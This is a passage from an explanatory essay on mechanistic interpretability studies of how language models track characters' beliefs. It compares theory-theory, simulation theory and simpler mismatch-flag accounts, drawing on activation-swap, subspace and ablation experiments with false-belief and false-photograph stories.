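A simpler account also fits the results. The network might have no pointer or address and just copy "Bob can see" from the visibility sentence to the question, gradually, over layers 24 to 31. Halfway through the copying, swapping only one side would leave some of the old information on the other, so the answer might not change. Swapping both sides would replace all of the old information and change the answer. In the coffee and tea experiment, the pointer account predicted an answer that the simpler accounts did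 not. No experiment has yet tested the visibility lookback in this way.

The researchers also could not identify the payload. Bob and Carla are the only characters, so several payloads would lead to the same answer about the cup: Carla's ordering ID, the ordering ID of her drink, or just the information that Bob knows everything. The researchers blocked attention from the second visibility sentence to earlier sentences, then restored it one layer at a time. Blocking any of the earlier sentences hurt performance, and some of the damage remained after layer 15, by which point the characters' ordering IDs are in place. They think this suggests that more information is gathered at the second visibility sentence, and speculate that the payload is the ordering ID of the observed character. If so, the network answers a question about Bob and the cup by looking up Carla and the cup.

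Stories with three characters could distinguish between these possibilities, since "Bob can see Carla" would then differ from "Bob can see everything". But when Prakash and colleagues tried such stories, none of the three models consistently answered the visibility questions correctly.

### Other models and other stories

The whole-vector swaps gave similar results in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, although the researchers didn't have the computing power to search for subspaces in these models. All three models could also answer questions about stories with three characters, three objects and three drinks if the stories had no visibility sentences. The researchers ran the swaps on the Qwen model with those stories and again found the binding and answer lookbacks.

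The researchers also tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct on BigToM, whose stories include false beliefs. They describe this evidence as preliminary because the stories don't allow all the same experiments. In one story, the first state is "oat milk" and the second is "almond milk", which is the right answer. The counterfactual came from an unrelated story whose right answer was its first state, "thrilling plot". Swapping in the counterfactual's vector at the last token made the model answer "oat milk" at layers 33 to 51 and "thrilling plot" after layer 59. These ranges are close to the ones for CausalToM.

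This also helps clarify what "first" refers to. Both kinds of milk are possible contents of one character's belief, so the vector can't simply be recording which character comes first. But it might record whether a state comes before or after the change, rather than the order of mention, since the two coincide when a story introduces one state and then replaces it with another.

The visibility results were similar. A swap at the visibility sentence alone worked up to layer 17, a swap at the question alone worked after layer 26, and swapping both worked throughout. But the subspace that held the answer pointer in BigToM differed significantly from the one in CausalToM, and Prakash and colleagues leave the reason to future work. This matters for the idea of tacit knowledge as a common cause, because although the network seems to follow the same steps in both sets of stories, no single subspace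 has been shown to hold the pointer in both.

### Longer lists of characters

Ordering IDs work less well when there are many items to order. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", with up to 20 pairs or triples. Geiger also co-wrote the lookback study. The swaps were designed so that three possible mechanisms would each give a different answer. A positional mechanism takes the answer from the same place in the list, as an ordering ID would. A lexical mechanism finds the pair or triple that contains the name in the question. A reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer word itself, and fails if that word isn't in the text.

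The positional mechanism dominated for the first and last groups. In the middle of a long list it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many of the others came from nearby groups, as if the pointer were blurred. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in one causal model, which gives each group i a score:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

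Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. N is a bell curve centred on p whose width depends on where p is in the list. Each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The weights come from training, and those for the last two terms vary with position. For one task with Gemma 2 2B, the similarity between this model's predictions and the network's was 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A purely positional model without the bell curve scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for giving every group equal probability.

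These tasks involve no beliefs, and the low score for position comes from swaps that put the three mechanisms in conflict in long lists, so it doesn't contradict the "beer" result. But in a story with two characters, each character is either first or last, and ordering IDs work best in those positions. A story with ten characters would probably need a different high-level model, with a lexical route as well as a positional one.

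No independent group seems to have repeated the CausalToM swaps by October 2026, but two later papers are related. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) builds on the visibility lookback, but it tests how belief depends on sight only by editing the text and doesn't locate that step in the network. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) tested two newer models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, on questions about beliefs about other people's beliefs. When the models were right, hiding the paragraph describing the event that settled the question cut the log-probability of the answer by 12 to 17 nats, and a drop of 12 nats makes an answer about 160,000 times less likely. Hiding paragraphs that bore only on a shorter version of the question had much less effect. Many wrong answers came from using the paragraph for the wrong person's perspective. These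 results fit the idea that models select evidence for the perspective in the question, though they don't test ordering IDs or pointers.

### How much of this is mindreading

Prakash and colleagues say they found strong evidence of a systematic solution to belief tracking rather than superficial statistical association. The swaps support this for the stories without visibility sentences, since memorised answers to familiar stories would not explain why the network answered "beer".

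The solution has some of the structure that theory-theory requires. The vector at "coffee" links an agent (Carla), an object (the cup) and a description of it (coffee), which correspond to three of the four parts of Leslie's format. The missing part is the attitude, because nothing in the experiments shows that the network stores the link as something Carla *believes* rather than something she did. The question "What did Carla put in the cup?" has the same answer as the question about her belief, so a network could answer both by looking up who did what. The study reports no swaps with the question about what Carla did, or with one about what the cup really contains.

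Visibility sentences make this harder to dismiss, since Bob never touches the cup and still counts as believing that it holds coffee, so the model has to use information about what he could see. But the evidence for this part of the algorithm is the weakest, and the prompt states that observing an action produces a belief. Theory-theorists claim that a mindreader already has such rules before reading the story. The model may be applying a rule it has just read in the prompt, so its success doesn't show that it had the rule beforehand. Running the same swaps without the instructions would help settle this, if the models could still do the task.

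CausalToM doesn't test the other half of theory-theory, the step from belief and desire to action. Nobody in the stories wants anything, and none of the questions are about what Bob will do next. If the network has a variable for what Bob believes, we don't know whether it would use it to predict that he will serve the bottle to a customer who ordered beer.

The late lookup, which theory-theory allows, affects where researchers should look for a belief. In stories without visibility sentences, the information needed for the answer is at the drink tokens by layer 38, but the network selects the right drink only at the end of the prompt, after it has processed the question. A search confined to the story might therefore find the links between Carla, the cup and coffee, but no single state for "what Carla believes".

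The results also don't count against simulation theory, because the study tested only one algorithm. A network could use lookbacks to retrieve facts for its own answers and then reuse those lookbacks on the facts available to Carla. Earlier work found something like the answer lookback in tasks that don't involve minds, such as tracking which box contains which object. Lookbacks are therefore probably not specific to beliefs, but that is compatible with both simulation and a theory that runs on general-purpose parts.

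The authors' claims are mostly modest. Their conference slides are titled *LLMs use Lookbacks to solve simple Theory of Mind tasks*, and they caution in the paper that the findings concern computational mechanisms and are not evidence of conscious reasoning or sentience. But their conclusion describes the mechanism as handling "partial knowledge and false beliefs". CausalToM supports the claim about partial knowledge, while the evidence about false beliefs comes only from the preliminary work on BigToM.

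## Simulation as the reuse of one's own reasoning on pretend inputs

A simulation theorist can accept most of the theory-theorist's equations for K (whether Sally saw a move), B (where she thinks the marble is) and R (where it really is). The two disagree about how the network gets from K to B. According to simulation theory, the network takes the process it already uses to work out where an object is and runs it again on what Sally saw.

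Call this process place. Its inputs are a starting place x and a value m, which is 1 if the marble moves and 0 if it doesn't:

place(x, m) = x xor m

The simulation model uses it twice:

R = place(L, M)

K = M and S

B = place(L, K)

The equation for K is the filter, which builds Sally's inputs by leaving out any move she missed. In the story where Anne moves the marble from the basket to the box while Sally is away, the network's own conclusion is place(0, 1), which is the box, and Sally's belief is place(0, 0), which is the basket. The model also needs a quarantine, which sends R to questions about reality and B to questions about Sally. Without it, a network that had just pretended to miss the move might report that the marble was still in the basket. (Goldman uses the word more broadly, to include keeping one's own knowledge out of the pretence, and blames failures of quarantine for egocentric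 errors.)

In this form the model is a hybrid of simulation and theory, like the one Stich and Nichols came to defend, because "people don't learn of moves they didn't see" is a rule about minds. A version with less theory could replace the rule with more pretence, so that the mindreader imagines standing outside the house and works out what is visible from there.

Simulation theory holds that one piece of machinery computes both R and B, but the equations don't specify this. A causal model gives each variable its own mechanism, so the equations would be the same if two pieces of machinery happened to compute the same function.

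### What "offline" means without a body

Philosophers say that human mindreaders run their decision-making system offline when they disconnect it from action. A language model that only writes text has no motor system to disconnect. It can write "the box" either as its own move in the marble game or as a prediction of Sally's move, and in both cases the same last step converts the residual stream into the next token.

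The difference can lie in which later computations use the result. A pretend conclusion is offline if it affects only the answers about Sally. "Offline" therefore means the same as "quarantined", and a researcher can test for it by swapping B and checking that the network doesn't change its answer about where the marble is, or about which container it would open itself. A model that operates software has something closer to a motor system, since some of the words it writes are commands. For such a model, it would matter a good deal whether a simulated decision could turn into a real one.

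R is the network's "own" conclusion only in the sense that the network reasons from the whole story, unrestricted by any character's viewpoint. The network has no beliefs about a real marble, because the marble exists only in the story.

A transformer can run one routine on two sets of inputs because its weights are the same at every token position and for every question. But each layer runs only once at each position, so the routine has to come after the filter. In the lookback study, information about who could see whom seemed to reach the question at around layers 24 to 31. If a network had already worked out in earlier layers where things were, it would need a second copy of the routine in later ones, which is not reuse in simulation theory's sense. This problem doesn't arise if the network leaves both computations until it reaches the question, or if the model writes out its reasoning,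 because it then runs all its layers again for every new token.

### What reuse predicts

If the network uses one routine both to reason about the world and to attribute beliefs, the routine's internal states should be exchangeable between the two kinds of run. Suppose the network reads a story without Sally, in which the marble starts in the box and Anne moves it to the basket. Asked where the marble is, the network computes place(1, 1), which is the basket. In another run, Sally sees the marble go into the basket and nobody moves it. Asked where she will look, the network computes place(0, 0), which is also the basket. A researcher then takes the value of m from the story without Sally and inserts it into the run about her. The routine computes place(0, 1), so the network should answer that Sally will look in the box, although the answer in both original runs was the basket.

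Pairing each of the four stories without Sally with each of the eight that include her gives 32 pairs. For each of the eight, exactly one of the four produces an answer that is wrong for both stories, so 8 pairs can test the exchange in this way.

Exchanging the routine's output, by taking "box" from a story without Sally and inserting it as her belief, is easier but gives much weaker evidence of reuse. Two separate routines in a network could use the same format for locations, just as two calculators with different circuits can show a result in the same digits. Even the exchange of m could succeed if two routines happened to take their inputs in the same format.

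Damaging the routine is therefore the more direct test, although the damage won't necessarily distort both kinds of answer in the same stories. The table shows the errors that three kinds of damage would cause across the eight stories.

| What the damaged routine does | Wrong about reality | Wrong about Sally's belief | Wrong about her belief in the two false-belief stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores every move | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 2 |
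| Always treats the marble as moved | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 2 of 2 |
| Always gives "basket" | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 2 |

In the false-belief stories (top row), the damage ruins the answers about reality but leaves the answers about Sally intact. The answers about Sally stay correct only because she saw no move in those stories, so a routine that ignores moves still gets them right. A researcher who used only these stories might mistakenly conclude that the network has separate machinery for beliefs.

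A better test compares the network's answer about Sally with its answer about reality in a story that contains only what she saw. Both answers are place(L, K), so they should be the same however the damage changes place. This is a stricter test than checking whether both answers get worse, which could also happen if the researcher had damaged story comprehension in general.

Simulation theory doesn't predict that all damage will spread. If the filter breaks and lets every move through, B equals R, and the network makes errors about Sally in the two false-belief stories but still answers correctly about reality. So components that matter only for beliefs are compatible with simulation, as long as they belong to the filter or the quarantine.

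### Simulation by prompt

Researchers can prompt a language model to go through the steps of a simulation explicitly, without examining its internals. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses one prompt to have the model list the events in a story that a character knows about, and a second to give it only those events and the original question. On false-belief questions from BigToM, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 41% to 70.5%. Accuracy reached 96% when people selected the events instead. With both steps in a single prompt, accuracy was only about 51%, and the model often answered with what was actually true rather than what the character believed.

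So GPT-3.5 could usually draw the right conclusion from the right inputs, and most of its errors came from filtering the story. The experiment can't show whether a network filters the story internally without being told to. Stronger models also need less help with filtering. GPT-4 scored 89% on these questions without the help and 92% with it. The question in the second prompt was still about what the character believes, so the model never had to treat the filtered story as fact.

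Wilf and colleagues also tried 30 questions based on real-world text, where the narrator doesn't know everything. One was about why a blogger's romantic interest had not answered a message. In building that person's point of view, GPT-3.5 inferred from a passing mention of studying that schoolwork might have come first. In other cases it made up premises that the text didn't support. Simulating real people often requires guessing the pretend inputs, whereas the filter in the running example only deletes information.

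### Aoki and Kawahara's experiment

Aoki and Kawahara (2025), in *Testing Simulation Theory in LLMs’ Theory of Mind*, looked for simulation inside the network using BigToM stories. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in the true-belief version but not in the false-belief version. The model chooses between two lettered answers about what Noor believes the pitcher contains.

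To represent Noor's point of view, they had GPT-4o mini rewrite each story in the second person ("You grab a milk pitcher") and the answer options in the first person. They also removed whatever Noor didn't know. The rewritten false-belief story therefore ends after the oat milk goes into the pitcher, while the true-belief story keeps the swap because Noor saw it.

They recorded the residual stream at the last token, at the same layer, for three versions of every story:

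- x, from the original false-belief story about Noor
- y, from the rewritten false-belief story, in which "you" know only about the oat milk
- z, from the rewritten true-belief story, in which "you" saw the swap

For y and z, they ran each story with the answer options in both orders and averaged the two vectors, so that the result would not depend on whether the correct answer was "a" or "b".

If the network answers the question about Noor by taking her perspective, x should contain something like y. Aoki and Kawahara fitted a linear map W, which they call the perspective projection, to predict y from x. They used ridge regression, which penalises large weights:

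minimise Σ ‖W xᵢ − yᵢ‖² + λ‖W‖²

where the sum runs over the training stories and λ is 0.0001. A good fit would show only that x carries information about y, so they then edited x. The new vector is the one that minimises

‖W x_new − z‖² + α‖x_new − x‖²

The first term makes the projection of the new vector resemble the state for "you saw the swap", and the second keeps the vector close to the original. If the network uses the projected perspective, it should now answer that Noor believes the pitcher contains almond milk, even though she still misses the swap in the story.

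As a control, they made the same edit with y in place of z. The projection of x should already be close to y, so the answer should rarely change. The net effect is the share of stories in which the answer changed to "almond milk" (or its equivalent) after the edit towards z, minus the same share after the edit towards y. A perfect result would be 1.

The two models were Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, both with 80 layers. They answered 198 and 196 of the 200 original false-belief questions correctly. Aoki and Kawahara used four fifths of these stories to fit the projection, which left about 40 for the edits. They tried 11 values of α at every fifth layer, for a total of 176 combinations per model.

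The largest net effect was 0.23 for Llama and 0.20 for Qwen, both at layer 75. Llama also reached 0.18 at layer 45. In most other combinations, the effect was zero or near zero. When α was too small, the edit disrupted the network so badly that it produced neither letter, and when α was too large, the answer didn't change. Aoki and Kawahara conclude that simulation theory may partially explain how these models attribute beliefs. They acknowledge that the effects are far from 1 and that the models may also use other methods, such as heuristics.

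With about 40 test stories, 0.23 is a difference of about nine stories. It is also the best of 176 results on the same stories, so it probably overstates the effect. In some combinations the control edit changed more answers than the real one, with a net effect as low as −0.12, which gives some idea of how much the results vary by chance.

### Whether the edit shows simulation

One strength of the experiment is that the rewritten false-belief story is a run on limited information, as the exchange test requires. But the edit is not an exchange, because the new vector comes from an optimisation and probably is not one that any story would produce. For Llama, whose vectors have 8,192 numbers, W has about 67 million entries, and the researchers fitted them to about 158 pairs of vectors. Like a probe, such a map can draw on information in x that later layers never use.

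The control also doesn't account for the size of the edit. If the projection works well, W x is already close to y, so the control edit barely changes the vector, while the edit towards z changes it more. With only two possible answers, a large enough disturbance could flip the answer for reasons unrelated to Noor's perspective. An edit of the same size towards the state for an unrelated story would help to rule this out.

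Layer 75 may also be too late for this test. When Prakash and colleagues ran swaps on BigToM with an earlier Llama model of the same size, the last token already held the answer itself after layer 59. Noor's vector at layer 75 therefore probably reflects an answer that the network has already computed. Averaging over the order of the options removes the letter from z but leaves the content, because the answer is "almond milk" in both orders. The edit may just have moved the vector for "oat milk" towards the vector for "almond milk". This is less of a problem for the result at layer 45, but that result comes from about seven stories in one model, and Qwen showed no effect at that layer.

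The wording of the rewritten question also matters, because it asks whether you *believe* the pitcher contains oat milk rather than what is in the pitcher. Theory-theorists such as Gopnik hold that people attribute beliefs to themselves using the same theory they apply to others. On that view, "Noor believes" and "you believe" should share internal states because both use the theory. Simulation theorists can answer with Gareth Evans's point, which Gordon developed, that I find out whether I believe something by asking whether it is true, and need no theory of my own mind to do so. Both accounts predict the overlap that Aoki and Kawahara looked for. Asking what is in the pitcher would avoid the dispute, since nobody thinks that answering requires a theory of belief.

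Using the second person may not make the perspective the model's own, either. A language model told that "you" are a barista may represent "you" as one more character. The experiment would then compare two attributed beliefs without testing the network's own reasoning about the world.

### Exchanging a belief for a fact

Steele and colleagues made plain swaps between questions about belief and questions about reality. In their stories, Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red. They used distributed alignment search to find a subspace that controls which colour the network gives as Anna's belief. When they used the same subspace on questions about the real colour, it kept 89% to 95% of its effect. This held in models from three families (Qwen, Mistral and OLMo). The networks therefore seem to put the colour in the same place whether the question is about Anna's belief or the cup itself.

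A different pair of subspaces, at the question, selects whether the network reports the colour Anna believes or the real one. Steele and colleagues call these subspaces routers. Swapping one of them changes the answer from the real colour to Anna's, or the reverse, without bringing over the colour from the other story. The subspaces that select belief and reality are nearly perpendicular, so they don't appear to be two settings of one switch.

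A simulation theorist could take the shared subspace to be the output of the shared routine and the routers to be the quarantine. But the story states both colours, so the network doesn't have to infer either one or run a routine like place. The experiment shows that beliefs and facts can be represented in the same subspace, but not that the same routine computes them.

Steele and colleagues also used stories in which the network has to infer the belief. For example, Anna saw Ben paint the cup blue but didn't see it turn red afterwards. In base models, which haven't been further trained to follow instructions, a subspace trained on stated beliefs also controlled inferred ones, and vice versa, at 74% to 97% of its usual strength. (In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, transfer from stated to inferred beliefs fell to 47%.) Inferred beliefs therefore seem to end up in much the same place as stated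 ones. The most important comparison for testing simulation theory is between an inferred belief and an inferred *fact*, where the network works out the real colour from a story containing only the events that Anna saw.

### Separate heads for beliefs and facts

Three studies from 2026 found differences between how models handle themselves and how they handle others, or between what they know and what they attribute to others. These differences seem to count against the theory that the same reasoning serves both.

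Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, describe an AI system that proposes and runs interpretability experiments. One case study is about belief. Its prompts pair a well-known fact with a character who gets it wrong. For example, James believes that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, and the model must complete a sentence about either where James thinks the final is or where it really is (New Jersey). They call the second task "personal belief", since it tests whether the model sticks to what it learned in training.

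In Pythia-1B, a small open model, disabling a single attention head in layer 4 cut accuracy on James's belief from 86% to 34% and left accuracy on the fact at 71%. Disabling three later heads cut accuracy on the fact from 78% to 21%, while accuracy on James's belief rose to 100%. Disabling random heads had little effect. The system found comparable heads in OLMo and Qwen models, although disrupting answers about facts generally required disabling more heads in larger models.

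The size of these drops is informative. The model had to choose between two completions, so guessing would give 50%. At 34% and 21%, it more often preferred the other answer, giving the fact when the question was about James and James's view when the question was about the fact. Both pieces of information apparently survived the damage, and what broke was the choice between them. The heads look more like parts of a quarantine than parts of a reasoning routine. (The same choice can go wrong in much larger models. In multiple-choice stress tests, GPT-5.4 reported the character's belief correctly in only 49% of cases.)

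The method would also have discarded any shared routine. It excluded heads that were strongly associated with world knowledge, and it counted a set of heads as localised only if disabling them lowered performance on the other belief task and on world knowledge by no more than 10 percentage points. A head that mattered equally for facts and beliefs would have been excluded. Wang and colleagues therefore show that some heads are specialised, but not that all the machinery is separate. In any case, the prompt states what James believes, so there is nothing to simulate.

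The order in which these abilities develop does little to distinguish simulation from theory-theory. Simulation predicts that a model will learn to track the facts of a story before it learns to attribute false beliefs, because a network can't reuse a routine before it has one. Theory-theory predicts the same order, because a theorist also needs the facts. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tests OLMo 2 models at different points in training on 192 false-belief passages. It also asks where the object really is and who put it there, because a model probably has to keep track of the situation before it can attribute a belief that differs from it. The Mechanist study found the opposite order in Pythia-1B, which became good at reporting James's belief early in training and learned to hold on to the fact later. This is only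 weak evidence against simulation, because the model can copy a stated belief from the prompt.

### Models that misjudge or disown their own minds

Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, asked whether training models not to claim consciousness also weakens their mindreading. They altered the activations of three fairly small Llama and Gemma models to reverse some of the effects of safety training. The models then credited themselves with much more of a mind, and their ratings rose by about 2.1 points for consciousness and 2.9 for agency.

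Scores on three theory-of-mind tests did not change significantly. They rose by 2.4 points on one and 0.8 on another, and fell by 4.2 on HI-ToM, which tests reasoning about beliefs about other people's beliefs. The fall had a p-value of 0.063, so a modest effect remains possible. Kim and colleagues also compared directions in the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model before and after instruction training. The direction for attributing minds to non-human things came to oppose the direction for safety, while the theory-of-mind direction's relation to safety did not change significantly.

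This has little bearing on simulation theory, which concerns the reuse of reasoning, such as working out where a marble is. A model can reuse its reasoning whether or not it describes itself as conscious. Goldman's version is slightly more open to challenge because it relies on introspection, but it requires only an ability to recognise a belief or a decision, which a questionnaire about souls and sentience doesn't measure.

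*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) reports a result that is harder for simulation theorists to set aside. Ackerman had 28 language models play a text game in which characters, including the player, walk in and out of a room while others move objects between containers. At the end, someone has to name what is in a particular container. The player can pass without losing points, or give up half a point to ask for information or share it. When the teammate has to answer, the player should share information only if the teammate's is out of date. When the player has to answer, the player should ask only if their *own* information may be out of date.

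When they couldn't write out their reasoning, the most recent models matched the ten human participants in judging what others knew. No model did notably better than chance at judging what it knew itself, and scores on the self-knowledge task didn't correlate with scores on the other tasks. People did well on both. If models detected a teammate's ignorance by reusing the process that detects their own, those that judged others well should also have judged themselves well. With written reasoning, several recent models reached human level on self-knowledge too.

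This is a problem for the version of simulation theory in which models understand others by starting from knowledge of themselves. It is less of a problem for the model with place, which reuses reasoning about objects and involves no judgment about what the network itself knows. The tasks also differ in a way that may explain some of the gap. When the teammate's information is out of date, the story describes the change that the teammate missed. When the player's information may be out of date, the story ends with the player outside and others still in the room, so the network has to consider a change that the text never mentions. A filter that deletes known events could handle the teammate's case but would have nothing to delete in the player's. Ackerman could tell the two explanations apart with stories in which the teammate, too, may have missed something that the text leaves out.

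## Models with no belief variable, and the evidence for shared machinery

Theory-theory and simulation theory differ on how a mindreader works out what Sally believes, but both include a separate variable for her belief. Two simpler models have no such variable and also give the correct answer for all eight stories. One records where Sally last saw the marble, and the other tracks only whether something has gone out of date.

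### The last-seen place and the mismatch flag

Let V be the place where Sally last saw the marble. She saw it at its starting place, and she saw it move if K = 1 (K is still M and S). So

V = L xor K

and the model predicts that she will look in V. This is the kind of rule about behaviour that Povinelli and Vonk suggested for apes. Apperly and Butterfill's simpler system uses something close to V, which they call registration. An agent registers an object at a place if she encountered it there and hasn't encountered it anywhere else since. Registration relates an agent, an object and a place, while a belief can have any content at all, such as that the marble is hollow or that Anne is a thief.

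V has the same formula as B, so their values always match in these eight stories, and swapping either one gives the same predictions. The two differ only when Sally learns where the marble is without seeing it, for example when Anne tells her by telephone.

The other model doesn't work out Sally's view of things before it answers. It computes where the marble really is, and separately sets a flag, D*, to 1 if the marble moved without Sally seeing (D* has nothing to do with D, her desire):

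R = L xor M

D* = M and not S

answer = R xor D*

The flag indicates that some representation of the marble no longer matches reality. When the flag is 1, the model reverses the real location. The table shows both models for the four stories in which the marble starts in the basket.

| Story | Where the marble is | V (last seen) | D* (mismatch) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not moved, Sally away | basket | basket | 0 | basket |
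| Not moved, Sally watching | basket | basket | 0 | basket |
| Moved, Sally away | box | basket | 1 | basket |
| Moved, Sally watching | box | box | 0 | box |

If the second row is the original story and the third is the counterfactual, Sally thinks the marble is in the basket in both, so swapping B or V changes nothing. But swapping D* sets the flag in a story where nothing has moved, and the model answers "box", although the marble has never been there.

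Reversing the location works only because there are two containers. If the house also had a drawer, the flag would show that Sally's view was out of date but not which place she had in mind. A more practical version stores the old place as well as the new one and uses the flag to choose between them:

answer = L if D* = 1, and R otherwise

This gives the same eight answers, but the swap just described would now leave the answer at "basket", because the flag would select the starting place.

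Neither version of D* has to involve a mind. If the camera replaces Sally, the same equations give the marble's location in the photograph.

### The false-photograph task

In 1990, Deborah Zaitchik used photographs to test whether young children's trouble with false beliefs is specific to minds. In her task, according to the abstract in PsychTable, an actor photographs an object, which then moves to another place. The neuroscience news site The Transmitter describes a version in which Sally puts a ball in the basket and takes a Polaroid, and Anne then moves the ball to the box. Before seeing the picture, the child has to say where the ball will be in it. As in the false-belief task, the child must remember the old place and avoid naming the new one, but nobody in the story needs to have a false belief.

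Zaitchik found the photograph and false-belief tasks equally difficult for preschoolers, which suggests a general problem with outdated representations. Perner, Leekam and colleagues (1998), in *Misrepresentation and Referential Confusion*, also found the tasks equally difficult on average for three- and four-year-olds, but found no substantial correlation between children's performance on the two. Drawing children's attention to the back of the photo improved their answers, but drawing attention to the person with the false belief did not. Perner and colleagues concluded that the tasks require different abilities. They suggest that children in the photograph task are unsure whether the question is about the picture or the real scene.

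Stronger evidence for separate abilities came from children with autism. Alan Leslie and Laila Thaiss reported in 1992 that these children did very poorly on questions about belief but were at or near ceiling on comparable questions about pictures, according to the abstract in PsychTable. According to a caption in a Macmillan psychology textbook, typically developing four-year-olds showed the reverse pattern, doing better on beliefs than on pictures. So one task being harder can't alone explain the results. *Understanding photos, models, and beliefs* found a similar pattern with different picture tasks. Most participants with autism and most of a comparison group with intellectual disabilities passed these tasks, but the comparison group did significantly better on false belief. Leslie (2000) interprets such findings in terms of ToMM, his proposed processor dedicated to mental states.

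A weakness of this interpretation is that the photograph correctly shows where the ball was when Sally took it, while Sally's belief is wrong about where the ball is now. The two stories therefore differ in more than whether they involve a mind. Perner and Leekam, in *The curious incident of the photo that was accused of being false*, dispute that the photograph task shows an impairment specific to theory of mind. Morton Ann Gernsbacher and Melanie Yergeau go further and dispute the claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind at all.

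If children used one mismatch flag for both beliefs and photographs, and it caused most of their errors, the same children should tend to fail both tasks. They don't, so a shared flag can't be the main source of their difficulty, although a language model could still use one.

### Photographs as a test of networks

The closest thing to D* reported in a language model comes from a Dartmouth College undergraduate thesis, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Sahin, 2026). Sahin studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with matched prompts that varied an agent's belief, the state of the world and the correct answer. The thesis combines causal mediation with representational similarity analysis, which checks whether the stories that produce similar activations are the ones that should be alike under a given hypothesis.

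Some attention heads in the middle layers tracked whether an initial representation had diverged from the current state of the world. They affected the answers whether that representation was someone's belief or a photograph. A separate group of heads in later layers retrieved the answer. This resembles the version of the mismatch model that stores both places, with the middle heads acting as the flag and the later heads making the selection. Sahin concludes that the network probably reuses a general mechanism for detecting divergence, rather than relying on a specialised mindreading circuit or a memorised list of answers.

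The photograph condition makes this test more informative than most, but the study is student work on a single model. Causal mediation also does not establish exactly what the heads represent. If they hold D*, replacing their outputs in a story about Sally with their outputs from a photograph story should change the answer in the way the flag predicts.

*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) used false photographs for the opposite purpose. Neuroscientists locate the brain regions involved in mindreading by comparing activity during false-belief stories with activity during stories about outdated pictures. Tsvilodub and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for individual units in 20 language models. In one of their belief stories, Mia moves Tom's keys while he is out for a run, and in one of the control stories, a printed bus schedule has gone out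 of date. They also used stories about economic games, moral responsibility, and irony and deceit. For each set of stories, they set to zero the units whose activity differed most between the two kinds of story, choosing at most 1% of all units. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of units whose activity differed least.

Tsvilodub and colleagues asked whether mindreading shares machinery with pragmatics, which is working out what speakers mean beyond the literal meaning of their words. Across 48 models, average scores on the two kinds of task had a correlation of 0.68. In the 20 models with units removed, scores fell on both kinds of task, by an estimated 0.25 for mindreading and 0.30 for pragmatics on the scale of their regression. But these drops were only 0.06 and 0.07 larger than those from removing the control units, which suggests that the control removal did about three quarters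 as much damage. The drops were also larger than the control's for only some of the story sets. Scores on basic language tests did not clearly fall, but the drop in pragmatics wasn't clearly larger than the change in those scores. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence "suggestive", which seems right.

This peer-reviewed study doesn't contradict Sahin's thesis, because its method favours units that respond differently to beliefs and photographs. A unit that responded equally to both would tend to be left out. It might end up among the control units, which could be one reason removing those did so much damage.

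The study's further tests give some evidence for another kind of shared machinery. Removing the units selected with the belief and game stories had a similar effect on entity tracking, the task of keeping track of what is where as the text describes changes. The effect on other tasks, such as analogies, was less consistent. Simulation theory predicts this shared damage if the network reuses its routine for tracking objects. But on every account, mindreading requires the facts of the story, so the result could also come from damage to an earlier step that all the accounts include.

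### One slot for beliefs and facts

In their preprint on belief, Steele and colleagues use the term "value slot" for the subspace that holds the colour for both beliefs and facts. If the slot serves both, and separate routers select between them, then the part of the activations that controls the answer does not mark the stored colour as a belief. The evidence for this depends on several controls.

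The slot result held at five layers between a quarter and three quarters of the way through a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It also held when the researchers replaced colours with materials, and transfer was 94% in a larger Qwen model. A random subspace had about 3% of the effect. The headline range of 89% to 95% slightly overstates the result, since the OLMo model scored 89% in one direction and 85% in the other.

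In layers 1 to 28 of one model, a probe on the same colour tokens classified with perfect accuracy whether a colour came from the clause about Anna's belief or the clause about reality. These layers therefore encode the distinction, but the subspace that controls the answer doesn't depend on it. A researcher who used only the probe might have reported a dedicated representation of belief.

To check that the routers don't simply carry colours, the researchers took the inserted activation from a text about a different object with a third colour. Suppose Anna believes a red cup is blue, and the prompt ends "The cup is", which the network normally completes with "red". The inserted activation comes from a text in which someone believes that a hat is green. The network should answer "green" if the activation carries a colour, and "blue" if it selects a perspective. The network gave the believed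 colour of the original object in every case. The reverse insertion always changed the answer from the believed colour to the real one.

The routers also matter in runs without a swap. In OLMo, deleting the belief router reduced accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0%, and deleting the reality router reduced accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2%. Deleting a random subspace or the other router had almost no effect. Deletion, like swapping, can activate a dormant pathway, so these results don't prove that the network uses the routers, but the size and specificity of the effects make it likely that it does.

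One check failed in the Qwen models. Inserting the belief router when the network was already going to answer about the belief should have changed nothing, but it disrupted some of the answers. In Mistral, the answer stayed the same after 67% of these insertions, compared with 63% for a random baseline, so the check was uninformative. The smaller base Qwen model met the accuracy requirements on only one of five samples of stories, while the larger one met them on all five. The stories come from a few short templates, and no question asks what a character will do.

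These routers depend on the question, because they select Anna's view whether or not it is correct. This distinguishes them from the mismatch flag, which depends on the story and is 0 whenever Sally is right. In the main stories about belief and reality, the two colours always differ, so a mismatch flag would always be 1 and could not explain why the network answers the two questions differently.

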